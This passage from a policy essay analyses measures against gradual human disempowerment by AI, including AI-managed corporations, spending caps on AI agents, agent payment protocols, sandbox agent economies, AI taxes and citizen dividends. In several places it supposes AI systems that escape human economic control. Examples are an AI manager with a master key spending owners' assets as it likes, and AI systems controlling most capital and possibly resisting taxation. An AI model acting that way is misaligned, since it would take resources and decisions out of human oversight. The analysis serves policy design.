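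Ohio's bill would probably outlaw this arrangement, because it voids the appointment of an AI manager. But the bill would allow a human to own the same assets directly and have the same agent run them, with no public record of the ownership or the agent's role. The A-corp is clearly better for a victim of fraud, or for a regulator trying to measure how much wealth AI systems manage.

Arbel and colleagues list gradual disempowerment among the objections to their plan. Of the design's features, human ownership addresses this objection most directly, since profits belong to people and the public can see who those people are. But an AI manager with the master key could spend the A-corp's assets as it liked, which is the separation of legal ownership from control that Kulveit warned about. Market pressure might increase this separation, because A-corps that conserved their resources would be the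 most likely to survive, and paying an inattentive owner uses up resources. A statute that created A-corps could reduce this risk by guaranteeing that owners could revoke the master key without an AI manager being able to block them, and by requiring them to do so from time to time.

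## Restricting AI participation in markets

Limits on market participation would cover what AI agents do with their owners' money, which a ban on AI owning assets would not. Kulveit and colleagues do not define participation, but elsewhere in the paper they expect companies to let AI make decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers.

Participation could mean trading securities, buying and selling goods, signing contracts, setting prices, hiring people or lending. Software already does some of the work in each of these areas, so a general ban would forbid a lot of ordinary business.

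| Activity | What a general ban could stop | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trading securities | Index funds' automated orders | Limits that a broker applies before each order |
| Buying and selling goods | A supermarket's automatic reordering of milk | A daily cap on what agents may spend |
| Signing contracts | Most online checkouts | A delay before large deals take effect |
| Setting prices | Air fares that change with demand | A price range that a named person sets |
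| Hiring | Automatic offers of shifts to casual staff | A person who makes every offer of a permanent job |
| Lending | Credit card approvals within seconds | A cut-off score that a named person sets |

A ban on AI that exempts simpler software would be hard to enforce. A supermarket's ordering program might use simple arithmetic or a large neural network, and an inspector could not tell which from the orders. A company could also get around the ban by having an AI system write new simple rules every morning for ordinary software to carry out.

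### Narrower rules

The least demanding rule would require every AI agent that trades or signs contracts to have a named principal. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the know-your-customer rules that make banks find out who is behind an account. Naming a principal does not increase the number of decisions people make, but the other limits are hard to enforce without it.

Spending caps can apply per transaction, which stops a single large mistake, or per day, which stops a long run of small ones.

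A delay before large deals would give the principal time to cancel. American merger law already makes companies wait, usually for 30 days, before completing a large acquisition, so that the authorities can examine it. A similar rule might suspend for 48 hours any contract over $1 million that an agent signs, and notify the principal. If the contract then took effect automatically, a principal who ignored the notices would in effect approve every contract. If it lapsed unless the principal confirmed it, the rule would amount to prior approval, with the same staffing costs. The other party would also have to hold its price for two days, which is tolerable for a warehouse lease but unworkable for share trades. Because an agent could avoid the threshold by splitting a deal into 11 contracts of $95,000, the rule would have to add up contracts between the same parties.

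Some markets could be for humans only. A narrow precedent is the US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, which bans software that gets round ticket sellers' purchase limits. A city might sell subsidised flats only to people who bid in person. However, a buyer in an online market can type in whatever an AI agent recommends. A strict ban would also shut out people who need an agent's help because they have a disability or do not speak the language.

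### Financial trading as a precedent

Automated securities traders have worked under special rules for about 15 years. A hedge fund that is not a member of a stock exchange trades through a broker, under the broker's identifier. By 2009, some brokers were letting customers' orders go straight to the exchange without any checks. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, the 2010 document in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5, cites an estimate that this "naked" access accounted for 38 percent of average daily trading in US stocks. A faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, would place $720 million of orders in two minutes, according to the same document.

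The rule requires brokers to check every order before it reaches the market. Their systems must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that look like mistakes. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and cannot rely on a customer's assurances. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The broker is legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, whether a person or a program decided to trade.

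The first enforcement case under the rule concerned Knight Capital, a large American broker. A technician had failed to copy new order-routing code to one of eight servers, and on 1 August 2012 an old function started running on that server instead. While handling 212 customer orders, the system sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes. Knight traded over 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. In October 2013 the company agreed to pay a $12 million penalty.

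The penalty was less than 3 percent of the loss, so the loss probably did more than the penalty to make other brokers careful. A limit meant to preserve human influence would have to rely on penalties alone, because a company whose agents trade profitably without supervision gains from breaking the rule.

The EU regulates the firms that run trading algorithms. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), a firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Firms must test algorithms away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise each deployment. Firms must then release the algorithm within preset limits, for instance on the number and value of its orders. After an algorithm has repeated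 a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

That last requirement resembles a cap that a law against gradual disempowerment might use, because a person has to act before the software can continue. But the firm chooses the number of repetitions, and an employee could restart the system without asking why it stopped.

The American and European rules protect firms' finances and the stability of markets. They do not preserve a human share of trading decisions, so a firm whose software chose every trade could comply. The SEC cited an estimate that high-frequency trading already made up more than half of US stock trading, and its rule was not meant to reduce that share.

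Checks before each transaction, a responsible firm and an emergency stop could also work for AI agents that buy steel or advertising. They are easier to impose on share trading because orders have to pass through licensed brokers, whereas anyone can sell steel. Even in share trading, compliance is imperfect. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, still lists a lack of reasonable pre-trade limits among its findings about firms.

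### How AI agents pay in 2026

An AI agent can already pay for things in several ways. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, describes four main standards:

- **AP2**, from Google, provides a way to verify that a user authorised an agent's purchase.
- **ACP**, from OpenAI and Stripe, connects AI assistants to merchants so that a user can buy something during a conversation.
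- **MPP**, from Stripe and Tempo, lets machines pay one another for services such as access to an AI model.
- **x402**, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, builds payment into a request for a web page or data.

Under x402, a program requests something from a server, and the server replies with a price. The program repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature and records the payment on a blockchain. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) explains that a developer typically puts USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, into the agent's wallet, and the agent spends it without asking anyone to approve each purchase.

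Consumer shopping has developed more slowly. OpenAI first built ACP around a checkout inside ChatGPT but narrowed it to product discovery in March 2026, according to *How does agentic commerce work* by AAIF, an industry foundation.

The standards also differ in how an agent shows whom it acts for. AP2 uses three digitally signed records, described in Agentpedia's *Agent payment protocols compared*. An intent mandate records what the user asked for, a cart mandate records the exact items and price, and a payment mandate ties the charge to the user's consent. If someone asks for running shoes under £200 and the agent finds a pair for £202, a merchant or a court can compare the records and see that the agent exceeded its instructions. Visa has a separate protocol for what information agents should share with merchants.

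These records can show that someone authorised a purchase, but not that they thought about it. A user who tells an agent to "keep the office supplied" for a year could sign one mandate that covers thousands of purchases. The x402 record shows even less, because nothing in it distinguishes an agent from an ordinary script. Owners can declare their agents in public registries, but Hodge found that most do not.

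The law on delegation is also unsettled. Participants at a June 2026 roundtable of specialists said that no legally recognised framework existed for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, according to Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026). They disagreed about how much this mattered. Several thought courts could adapt existing law, as they had for automated trading.

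Nobody has a reliable figure for how much AI agents spend. The analytics company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, by the third quarter of 2026, more than 87 percent of them for less than ten cents. TRM Labs counted 198.9 million payments across three blockchains since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million. After Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves and other suspicious flows, $25.6 million remained. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of that appeared to come from agents, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million in more than a year. This estimate may be too low, because Hodge's test classifies an agent that keeps paying the same price as a script.

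Bitquery, a data vendor, put x402 transfers at $2.59 billion in August 2026, but most of that was people using one program to move their own money between blockchains. Excluding that program, the total was $317 million. These counts exclude agents' card spending. A legislature could therefore cap agents' spending now without disrupting much visible business, but it would have little data for choosing the amount.

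### Where a regulator could apply a limit

Banks and card companies are the easiest place to start enforcing limits, because they already know who holds each account and can decline a payment before it goes through. A law could require them to offer separate credentials for AI agents and to refuse payments above the legal limit.

Blocking a payment is much easier than reversing it. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* points out that when AI agents pay other agents in a chain, there is no established way to reverse a payment that went wrong. This favours checking payments before they go through, as brokers already do with share orders.

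Payments in digital currency have fewer points of control. Hodge found that 99.6 percent of the value on x402 moved in USDC. Circle, the American company that issues USDC, can freeze coins at a particular address, though that would be a crude way to enforce a daily cap. Facilitators are better placed to enforce one because they check each payment before it goes through. A law could require facilitators to be licensed and to know the principal behind every wallet. A company could try to avoid these rules by running its own facilitator, so the law would also have to stop merchants from accepting payments through unlicensed ones.

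Some participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable expected sellers to decide which agents could buy from them. A regulator could build on this by requiring large sellers to refuse any agent without a verified principal, but a dominant platform might use the requirement as an excuse to exclude its rivals' agents.

Some of the technology for a cap exists. According to the data company Dune, MPP has "sessions" in which an agent authorises a spending limit and then makes many small payments against it. A legal maximum on these limits would suit tiny payments much better than a delay or a review queue. Hodge notes that agents' payments are too small to trigger most controls based on value but numerous enough to trigger most based on count.

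### Why a spending cap must attach to the principal

Suppose a law lets each AI agent spend $10,000 a day without a person's approval. A firm that runs 1,000 agents can then legally spend $10 million a day without approval. The firm may not intend to evade the law, since an agent can copy itself to finish a job faster.

Adding a limit per transaction would not help. An agent that makes one eight-cent payment every second spends $6,912 a day without approaching either limit, and a thousand such agents spend $6.9 million a day.

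If the cap applies to the principal, the 1,000 agents share $10,000 a day, or $10 each, and the firm gains nothing by making another thousand copies. Rule 15c3-5 already works this way for brokers. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), its thresholds apply "in the aggregate for each customer", however many programs the customer uses.

A fixed limit does not suit principals of different sizes. Few households spend $10,000 a day, while a supermarket chain may spend $50 million. The law could instead let agents commit up to, say, 20 percent of a company's usual spending without approval. The supermarket chain's agents could then commit $10 million a day, the same as under the cap per agent. But the chain could not raise this limit by adding agents, and people would have to approve the other $40 million. Unlike the trading rules, this would reserve a share of decisions for people,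 though they might approve purchases without much thought.

The cap would need to cover commitments as well as payments. An agent that signs a ten-year lease at $9,000 a month spends less than $10,000 on the first day but commits the company to $1.08 million. The law would also have to treat companies under common control as one principal, as tax and competition law often do. Otherwise a firm could set up 1,000 subsidiaries, each with its own cap.

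Someone also has to total each customer's activity across providers, because a broker sees only the orders that pass through it and a customer with ten brokers can have ten thresholds. A regulator could collect every payment in a central database, but that would reveal much about people's lives and companies' plans. Making principals divide their allowance among providers in advance would be less intrusive. A household with a $10,000 cap might assign $6,000 to its card company and $4,000 to a wallet provider. Each provider would enforce its own part, and a public register would check only that the parts did not add up to more than the cap. Foreign providers that ignored the register would still be a problem.

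### Separating agent markets from the human economy

The limits above assume that agents trade in the same markets as people. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, considers giving agents their own markets, which it calls a "sandbox economy". The permeability of a sandbox economy is how much events inside it can affect the rest of the economy, and vice versa.

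Tomašev and colleagues treat permeability, or how open an agent economy is to the existing economy, as the main thing to control, but acknowledge that no single company or government can set it alone. At full permeability, agents take part in the existing economy. A completely sealed agent economy would be useless because nothing it produced could reach anyone. Tomašev and colleagues expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people design something else.

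One method is to give AI agents a separate currency, with rules on when anyone may exchange it for ordinary money and perhaps some human oversight of the exchanges. The aim is to contain crises like the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices fell more than 5 percent within minutes and then recovered. Tomašev and colleagues suggest testing agent economies on small problems, such as running a city's delivery vehicles. If those vehicles bid for charging points in their own credits and a fault drove the price up a thousandfold, deliveries would stop, but people would not lose their savings.

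A regulator could also cap how much each principal converts between credits and money in a day, without having to track every payment between agents.

Tomašev and colleagues also discuss auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing power. To stop one person from collecting many shares with fake identities, the scheme could require proof that each account belongs to a different human. This part of the proposal would do the most to preserve human influence, because people would get their purchasing power without having to work for it. The auctions would still be far from equal in practice, since more capable agents may bid better and people without agents would need another way to take part.

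People would have little to do with individual transactions. Tomašev and colleagues think agents will often act too fast for human oversight. AI systems would therefore monitor the markets, other automated systems would freeze suspicious accounts, and human experts would review only the hardest or most serious cases. They also mention that governments might outlaw transactions with unregistered agents. People would keep control mainly by writing the rules and deciding how much money could cross the boundary.

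A separate currency for AI agents would not protect jobs, because companies would still use agents to run warehouses if agents did it more cheaply than people. Tomašev and colleagues call the displacement of human workers perhaps the most significant challenge of a permeable agent economy.

The boundary could also weaken as the agent economy grew. Agents need electricity, land and computer chips, and as long as the sellers want dollars, a limit on converting credits to dollars also limits how much agents can buy. But a power company that used agents to manage its grid could spend credits on their services, so it would have a reason to accept credits for electricity. A regulator would have to forbid that trade early, while the power company could still do without it.

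## Taxing AI-generated revenue

A tax lets companies use AI as they like but takes part of the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues recommend progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, but this revenue is not yet a tax base, meaning a quantity that a tax office can measure and multiply by a rate.

### Attributing revenue to AI

Companies record what they sell and what they pay for, but not how much each input contributed to a sale. Suppose a law firm charges $5,000 for a contract that software drafted and a lawyer corrected in 20 minutes. The firm's accounts don't show how much of the $5,000 came from the software's work. There may be no right answer, because the client might not have paid for either the draft or the corrections alone. National statistics have the same gap, and Kulveit and colleagues want AI's share of GDP measured separately from the shares of labour and capital. *Welfare-Opaque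 Income* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to tax income when people delegate work to AI agents.

A legislature could use a formula to decide how much of a firm's revenue counts as AI-generated. A firm with revenue of $100 million might spend $20 million on AI services, $30 million on staff and $40 million on other inputs, leaving a profit of $10 million. AI accounts for $20 million of the $50 million it spends on AI and staff, or 40 percent. If the law attributes the same share of revenue to AI, the AI-generated revenue is $40 million, and a 10 percent tax on it raises $4 million. That is 40 percent of the firm's profit, and a firm with the same revenue and AI share would owe the same amount even if it were losing money.

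Under this formula, the tax would fall when AI gets cheaper, even if the AI does the same work. If the same AI services cost half as much, AI's share would fall to 25 percent and the tax to $2.5 million. The tax would also do little to protect jobs. If the firm replaced $15 million of staff with another $5 million of AI, its tax would rise from $4 million to $6.25 million, but it would save $10 million before tax, leaving it $7.75 million ahead.

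The firm could reduce its tax by buying finished work. If it paid a contractor $20 million for reports that the contractor's AI had written, the cost would count as "other inputs" and the firm's AI share would drop to zero. The contractor would owe tax on its own AI revenue, but that revenue could be at most $20 million instead of $40 million.

A 10 percent tax on the firm's purchases of AI services would be simpler. It would raise $2 million, and the seller could collect it with each invoice. However, it would raise nothing if the firm ran its own model. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) note that such a tax gives companies an incentive to develop their own AI, but add that doing so from scratch costs too much for most companies to bother if the tax is low. That cost matters less if a company can download a good enough model for free.

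Any tax specific to AI also has to define AI. Faivre and Cen ask whether a company that adapts someone else's model counts as a developer, and they expect firms to relabel internal work as something other than AI. Among other options, they suggest relying on companies' own marketing, so a firm that advertises an AI product would pay tax on all its data-centre activity. This would discourage exaggerated claims about AI, but a firm with loyal customers could avoid the tax by no longer calling its product AI.

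### Five possible tax bases

| Tax base | What the tax office measures | Who pays | A way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue attributed to AI | A share of sales, set by a formula | Companies that use AI | Buy finished work from a contractor |
| Tokens or computing | Units of text, hours of chip use or electricity | AI users or data centres | Run a model in-house, if the tax covers only purchases |
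| AI developers' profits | The developers' income minus their costs | AI companies | Shift profits to a related company |
| Capital income in general | Profits, dividends, interest and gains | Owners of every kind of capital | Put off selling assets that have gained value |
| Public shares in AI companies | A percentage of each company's shares | Existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink | Move the valuable business into a company that the law does not cover |

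Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Sellers already count them for billing, so a tax on them would be cheap to collect. But the tax would not depend on the value of the output, so a million tokens of idle chat would incur the same tax as a million tokens used to design a profitable drug. Faivre and Cen add that it would miss most of the work of training new models. A tax on data centres' electricity would cover training and companies that run their own models, because utilities meter all the electricity used. It would also tax ordinary cloud storage, unless someone worked out which electricity was used for AI.

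A tax on AI developers' profits could use figures that companies already report, but developers may not have any profits to tax. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $567 million. Most of the gains from AI may also go to the companies that use it, or to their customers through lower prices, and a tax on developers would not apply to those gains.

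Many companies earn revenue from both AI and other business, so the law would have to separate the two. Faivre and Cen mention requiring a dedicated subsidiary for AI. Arbel and colleagues propose A-corps, companies run by AI systems and owned by humans, which would also have separate accounts. But a parent company could pay its AI subsidiary $1 million for work worth $10 million, shifting the profit to the parent's untaxed business.

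A general tax on capital income avoids the problem of defining AI. If software replaces workers, the money they would have earned goes to owners, and the tax applies to it whichever company receives it. At 10 percent, the tax would take $1 million of the example firm's profit, whether or not the firm used AI. The disadvantage is that it could also discourage investments unrelated to AI, such as a baker's new oven, because it would tax their returns at the same rate.

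Taking shares requires no annual calculation of what AI earned. If a company with 90 million shares issues another 10 million to a public fund, the fund owns a tenth of the company and receives a tenth of any future dividends, regardless of how the company's accountants arrange its profits. But a growing company may not pay dividends for many years, and founders with special voting shares could keep control. The government would also gain whenever the company replaced people profitably, which gives it a reason to loosen the oversight rules and autonomy limits in earlier sections. Every tax in the table creates this incentive to some extent.

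### Splitting firms and taxing the same revenue twice

Progressive rates work reasonably well for people, who can't split into several taxpayers the way companies can. Suppose the law exempts the first $10 million of AI-generated revenue and taxes the rest at 20 percent. The firm in the example, with $40 million, would owe $6 million. If it split into four companies with $10 million each, they would owe nothing.

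Treating companies under common control as one taxpayer would stop a firm from lowering its tax simply by splitting into subsidiaries. A spending cap would need the same rule. But a firm could still sell its divisions to separate owners and trade with them under long contracts. A company's size is also a poor measure of its owners' wealth. Millions of pensioners may own a large company through their funds, while one billionaire may own a small one.

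Another defect of a revenue tax is that it applies again at every sale. Suppose a developer sells AI services for $20 million to a software company, which builds them into a product that it sells for $50 million to a consultancy, which charges its clients $100 million. If the law attributes all three companies' revenue to AI, a 10 percent tax collects $2 million, $5 million and $10 million, for a total of $17 million. A single company that did all three jobs would pay only $10 million, so companies could reduce their tax by merging. With progressive rates, a firm would have to work out whether it saved more by splitting up or by buying its suppliers, and neither change would help preserve human influence.

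A value-added tax (VAT) fixes this by letting each company subtract what it paid its suppliers. The three companies add $20 million, $30 million and $50 million of value, so a 10 percent VAT raises $10 million however they are organised. But a VAT that applied only to AI would bring back the attribution problem at every stage.

### Economists' models of robot taxes

Economists have studied taxes on robots for about a decade, mostly to learn whether they can reduce inequality at an acceptable cost. The usual presumption is against such taxes, because firms use robots to make other things, and a theorem by Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees holds that governments should not tax such inputs if they have enough other taxes available.

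*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2017) found an exception. Its model has routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government wants to help the routine workers but can see only people's incomes, not which kind of worker they are. If it gives generous support to people on low incomes, some non-routine workers will work fewer hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, so non-routine workers have less reason to cut their hours and the government can afford to be more generous.

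In the model, people choose an occupation before they start work and can never change it. The best robot tax is therefore temporary. It is 7 percent in the first decade, 3 percent in the second and 1 percent in the third, and falls to zero once the workers who chose routine jobs before the change have retired. A permanent tax would discourage younger people from training for other work.

In other models, too, the best tax is small or depends on how far automation has gone. MIT's *Should we tax robots?* reports that two MIT economists found that the best robot taxes are modest. Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots* (2023) found that a government should subsidise robots while they are expensive and tax them as they get cheaper, but that a separate robot tax adds almost nothing beyond adjusting the income tax. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) found that taxing AI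 becomes worthwhile once people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a different reason for a tax. When a firm lays off workers, they spend less, and the firm's competitors lose some of those sales. If ten similar firms share a market, each bears a tenth of the loss in demand that its own layoffs cause, and the tax would charge it for the other nine-tenths. The rate depends only on facts about the industry. But to collect the tax, the government would need to know how many tasks each firm had automated, which a firm's accounts don't show either.

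These taxes are meant to change what firms do, which conflicts with raising money. In *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026), a tax high enough to deter automation altogether collects nothing. Kulveit and colleagues want revenue for redistribution and for human jobs, which their tax would raise only if companies kept using a lot of AI.

The low rates in the robot-tax models are weak evidence against a higher tax on AI. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that displaced workers' children can find other work, an assumption that the theory of gradual disempowerment calls into question. Welfare in the models also depends only on people's consumption and leisure, not on citizens' influence over their government, so the models cannot show how much money would be worth giving up to protect that influence.

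### Public finance when AI does most of the work

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) assumes that machines can do essentially all economically valuable work, which is much closer to the assumption Kulveit and colleagues make. According to the paper's editor's note, Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, and Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

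They describe two stages. In the first, human labour loses most of its value but people still do nearly all the consuming. Governments that live off taxes on wages would be in trouble. If *α* is the share of income that goes to capital and *ε* measures how strongly people's hours respond to their take-home pay, the most that a tax on labour can raise, as a share of output, is:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

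With *ε* at 0.5 and labour earning 60 percent of income, taxes on wages can raise at most about 46 percent of output. If labour's share falls to 10 percent, they can raise less than 10 percent. American governments now collect about 25 percent of GDP in taxes, so no tax rate on wages could then fund governments at their present share of the economy.

Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. A consumption tax reaches people whether they live on wages or inherited wealth, and it does not penalise saving if its rate stays constant. They estimate that the United States would need a rate of about 37.5 percent to replace all its current taxes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) also favours consumption taxes during the transition but notes that they are generally regressive, since poorer people spend a larger share of their income. Korinek and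 Lockwood would offset this by paying everyone an equal sum from the proceeds, so that the poorest get back more than they pay.

They would tax AI services only when the buyer is the final consumer. A household would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, while the firm in the example would pay none on its $20 million of AI services. They argue that taxing business use would discourage investment and reduce the output available to share. They allow an exception for now, because a tax on technology that replaces workers could steer inventors towards tools that make workers more useful, but this stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

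In the second stage, AI systems control most of the economy's resources and use them for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more data centres. A consumption tax would miss nearly all of this activity. Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree, because whatever people take now cannot keep growing. In the simplest version of their model, the best annual tax on the AI systems' capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent. Under other assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, with capital growing by 20 percent a year, the best rate is about 11 percent.

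These rates are heavier than they sound because they apply to the whole stock of capital. If $100 of capital grows to $120 in a year, a 4 percent tax takes $4.80, about a quarter of the gain. An 11 percent tax takes about $13, or nearly two-thirds of it.

The model leaves out politics. It assumes that the AI systems, which own everything, neither resist the tax nor lobby against it, and that the government gives people all the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues would dispute both assumptions. The calculation is still useful because it shows that people could live very well on a modest share of a fast-growing AI economy if they could be sure of receiving it.

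### Proposals in the United States

Faivre and Cen list several recent American proposals with different tax bases. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, would start a public fund by taxing large AI companies once and collecting the tax in shares. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an AI Horizon Fund, to which technology firms would contribute money for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity.

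Others would charge for the use of models. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the investor Mark Cuban has proposed a charge per token, and Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan politician, included a "Token Tax" in a plan to protect workers. The paper gives reasons against taxing tokens. It also examines a levy of about 3 percent on revenue from models, the kind of tax that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested, but cannot determine what rate would raise the most money. It finds that a tax on physical robots would be hard to avoid, because companies cannot easily move robots abroad, but would not cover most of the AI that replaces office workers.

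OpenAI has revived a proposal by its chief executive, Sam Altman, for an American Equity Fund that would distribute the gains from owning AI. A 3 percent levy would be a small price for AI companies if it prevented stricter limits on what their systems are allowed to do, though the executives who propose such taxes may also sincerely want to share the gains.

Taxes have practical advantages over the other measures Kulveit and colleagues recommend. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass major tax bills by simple majority through budget reconciliation, whereas a minority of senators can usually block other bills. Tax agencies also already have auditors and the power to demand records, while the enforcers of an oversight mandate would have to acquire both.

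None of these taxes would yet replace much of what governments collect from workers. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, while federal individual income and payroll taxes raise more than $4 trillion a year. A 3 percent levy on Anthropic's revenue would raise about $2 billion a year. A 10 percent levy would raise $6.8 billion, less than 0.2 percent of those federal receipts. Even taking all of the company's revenue would replace less than 2 percent of them.

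The comparison could soon become outdated. Fortune reported that Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so it grew about twelvefold in a year. If it grew twelvefold again, a 10 percent levy would raise about $80 billion a year, still only about 2 percent of income and payroll taxes. To replace those taxes, a government would have to tax the companies that use AI, where it is hardest to tell how much revenue comes from AI, or tax capital or consumption in general.

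Uncertainty about growth is also an argument for shares. Korinek and Lockwood describe public stakes in AI companies as a form of insurance. If AI stalls, the public fund earns little, but governments can still tax wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares become valuable just as revenue from wage taxes falls sharply. This works best if the government acquires the shares before their price reflects what AI can do.

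### Whether a state that taxes AI still needs its citizens

A well-designed tax could replace the wages people lose to AI but further weaken their influence over the state. Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection to redistribution in section 5.2 of their own paper. A government that is funded by AI companies and pays its citizens an income no longer needs them. People who have lost their wages would then depend on a state that may be losing its own reasons to serve them.

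The evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a source such as oil rather than from their citizens' work. Political scientists developed the idea to explain governments in the Middle East. Citizens who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends, and a government with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and of powerful families.

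Qatar is perhaps the closest existing parallel to a state funded by AI revenue. Foreigners do most of the work, while citizens, a small minority of residents, receive generous benefits but have little say in how the country is run. This looks like what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment without absolute disempowerment.

The evidence from oil states is suggestive at best. Several Gulf states were monarchies before anyone found oil there, so oil may have preserved their form of government without creating it. Political scientists disagree about how much of the difference between oil states and others is due to oil. Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as an illustration and do not estimate the size of the effect. The comparison could also understate the danger, since even the richest oil states need people for the police and the army.

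Norway is the usual counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil and gas, puts the government's share into one of the world's largest investment funds, and normally spends only the fund's expected return, which it estimates at about 3 percent a year. It remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and it still collects high taxes from a population that mostly works. Its experience shows that strong institutions can survive a large unearned income, but the Norwegian state has always needed its citizens' work, so we can't learn from it what happens when a state no longer does.

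The comparison suggests that timing matters. A country that set up its AI fund and spending rules while its workers could still strike would be closer to Norway than one that waited until most of them lived on state payments.

### Davidson's claim and Kulveit's reply

Davidson is much more optimistic about taxation. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that even if AI systems earned high wages, humans could "easily tax that income at >50%" and distribute the proceeds. This is economically plausible. Korinek and Lockwood's 11 percent tax on capital would take even more of the gain, and people in their model still choose it because growth is fast enough for them to afford it.

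Kulveit objected that taxation, like property, depends on a state to enforce it. Davidson accepted that the state would matter more to people who needed tax revenue to live on, but said many would own capital and so would not need it.

The disagreement then depends largely on how many people own enough capital. Davidson expects only "a small fraction of" humans to have significant income from it. If that is right, Kulveit's point holds for most of the population, who would live on whatever the government chose to pay. Davidson's claim about "humans" is also really about governments. Suppose AI systems in the United States earned $10 trillion a year and a 50 percent tax gave each of 340 million people about $14,700. The officials who set the rate would have considerable power over everyone else, who could not threaten to stop earning the money because AI systems would be earning it.

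### Paying citizens directly

A government could try to reduce this dependence by giving people a direct claim on the money, outside officials' control. Alaska has tried a version of this by saving part of its oil revenue in a fund, and it has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature must approve the payment each year, like other spending. The size of the dividend has been a leading issue in state politics ever since. People defend a payment they receive directly, but the legislature can still cut or eliminate it in any year's budget.

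A constitution could protect the dividend better than a statute. It could, for example, require a fund to pay out 3 percent of its value each year in equal shares, and let any resident sue if the fund didn't pay. Courts would have to enforce this against a government that controlled the police and perhaps an automated army, so the protection would depend on officials continuing to obey judges.

Development economists have proposed a more roundabout design for oil-producing countries, in which the state pays all the oil money to citizens and then taxes part of it back. If AI revenue were handled this way, each citizen might receive $14,700 and owe $5,000 in tax. Citizens and the government would end up with the same amounts as if the government had kept the $5,000, but people would see how much the state was taking and might care more about how it spent the money. This design would not make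 the government depend on its citizens again. Governments have needed taxpayers' cooperation because taxpayers could work less or hide their income, whereas this government could deduct the $5,000 before paying.

Universal Basic Capital, which Korinek and Lockwood include among the preparations for advanced AI, would give individuals shares in AI companies. Once people own the shares, a government would find it harder, legally and politically, to confiscate them than to trim a budget. The shares could carry votes, giving people some explicit influence over the companies as well as an income. But few small shareholders vote, and many might let an AI agent vote for them.

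People could also sell their shares. Someone with debts might sell a lifetime's worth within a week of receiving them, and after 20 years a few investors might own most of what the government had handed out. A law could forbid sales, so that people could only collect dividends. That would keep ownership spread out, but it would also stop a parent from selling shares to pay for a child's operation, and lenders would soon offer loans repaid from future dividends.

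## Paying for or requiring human participation in key sectors

Kulveit and colleagues propose using part of the revenue from AI taxes to "subsidize human participation in key sectors", but they do not name the sectors. The sectors a government should choose depend on whether it wants to preserve people's influence over the state, their understanding of how it governs them, or their jobs.

### Which sectors are key

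The sectors that best fit the argument about gradual disempowerment are those where work gives people leverage over the state, such as the security forces, the courts and the civil service. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. If it does too much harm to the population they come from, they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They can also refuse particular orders. In August 1991, a KGB commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Judges and officials have a milder form of this power because they decide how strictly to apply a law.

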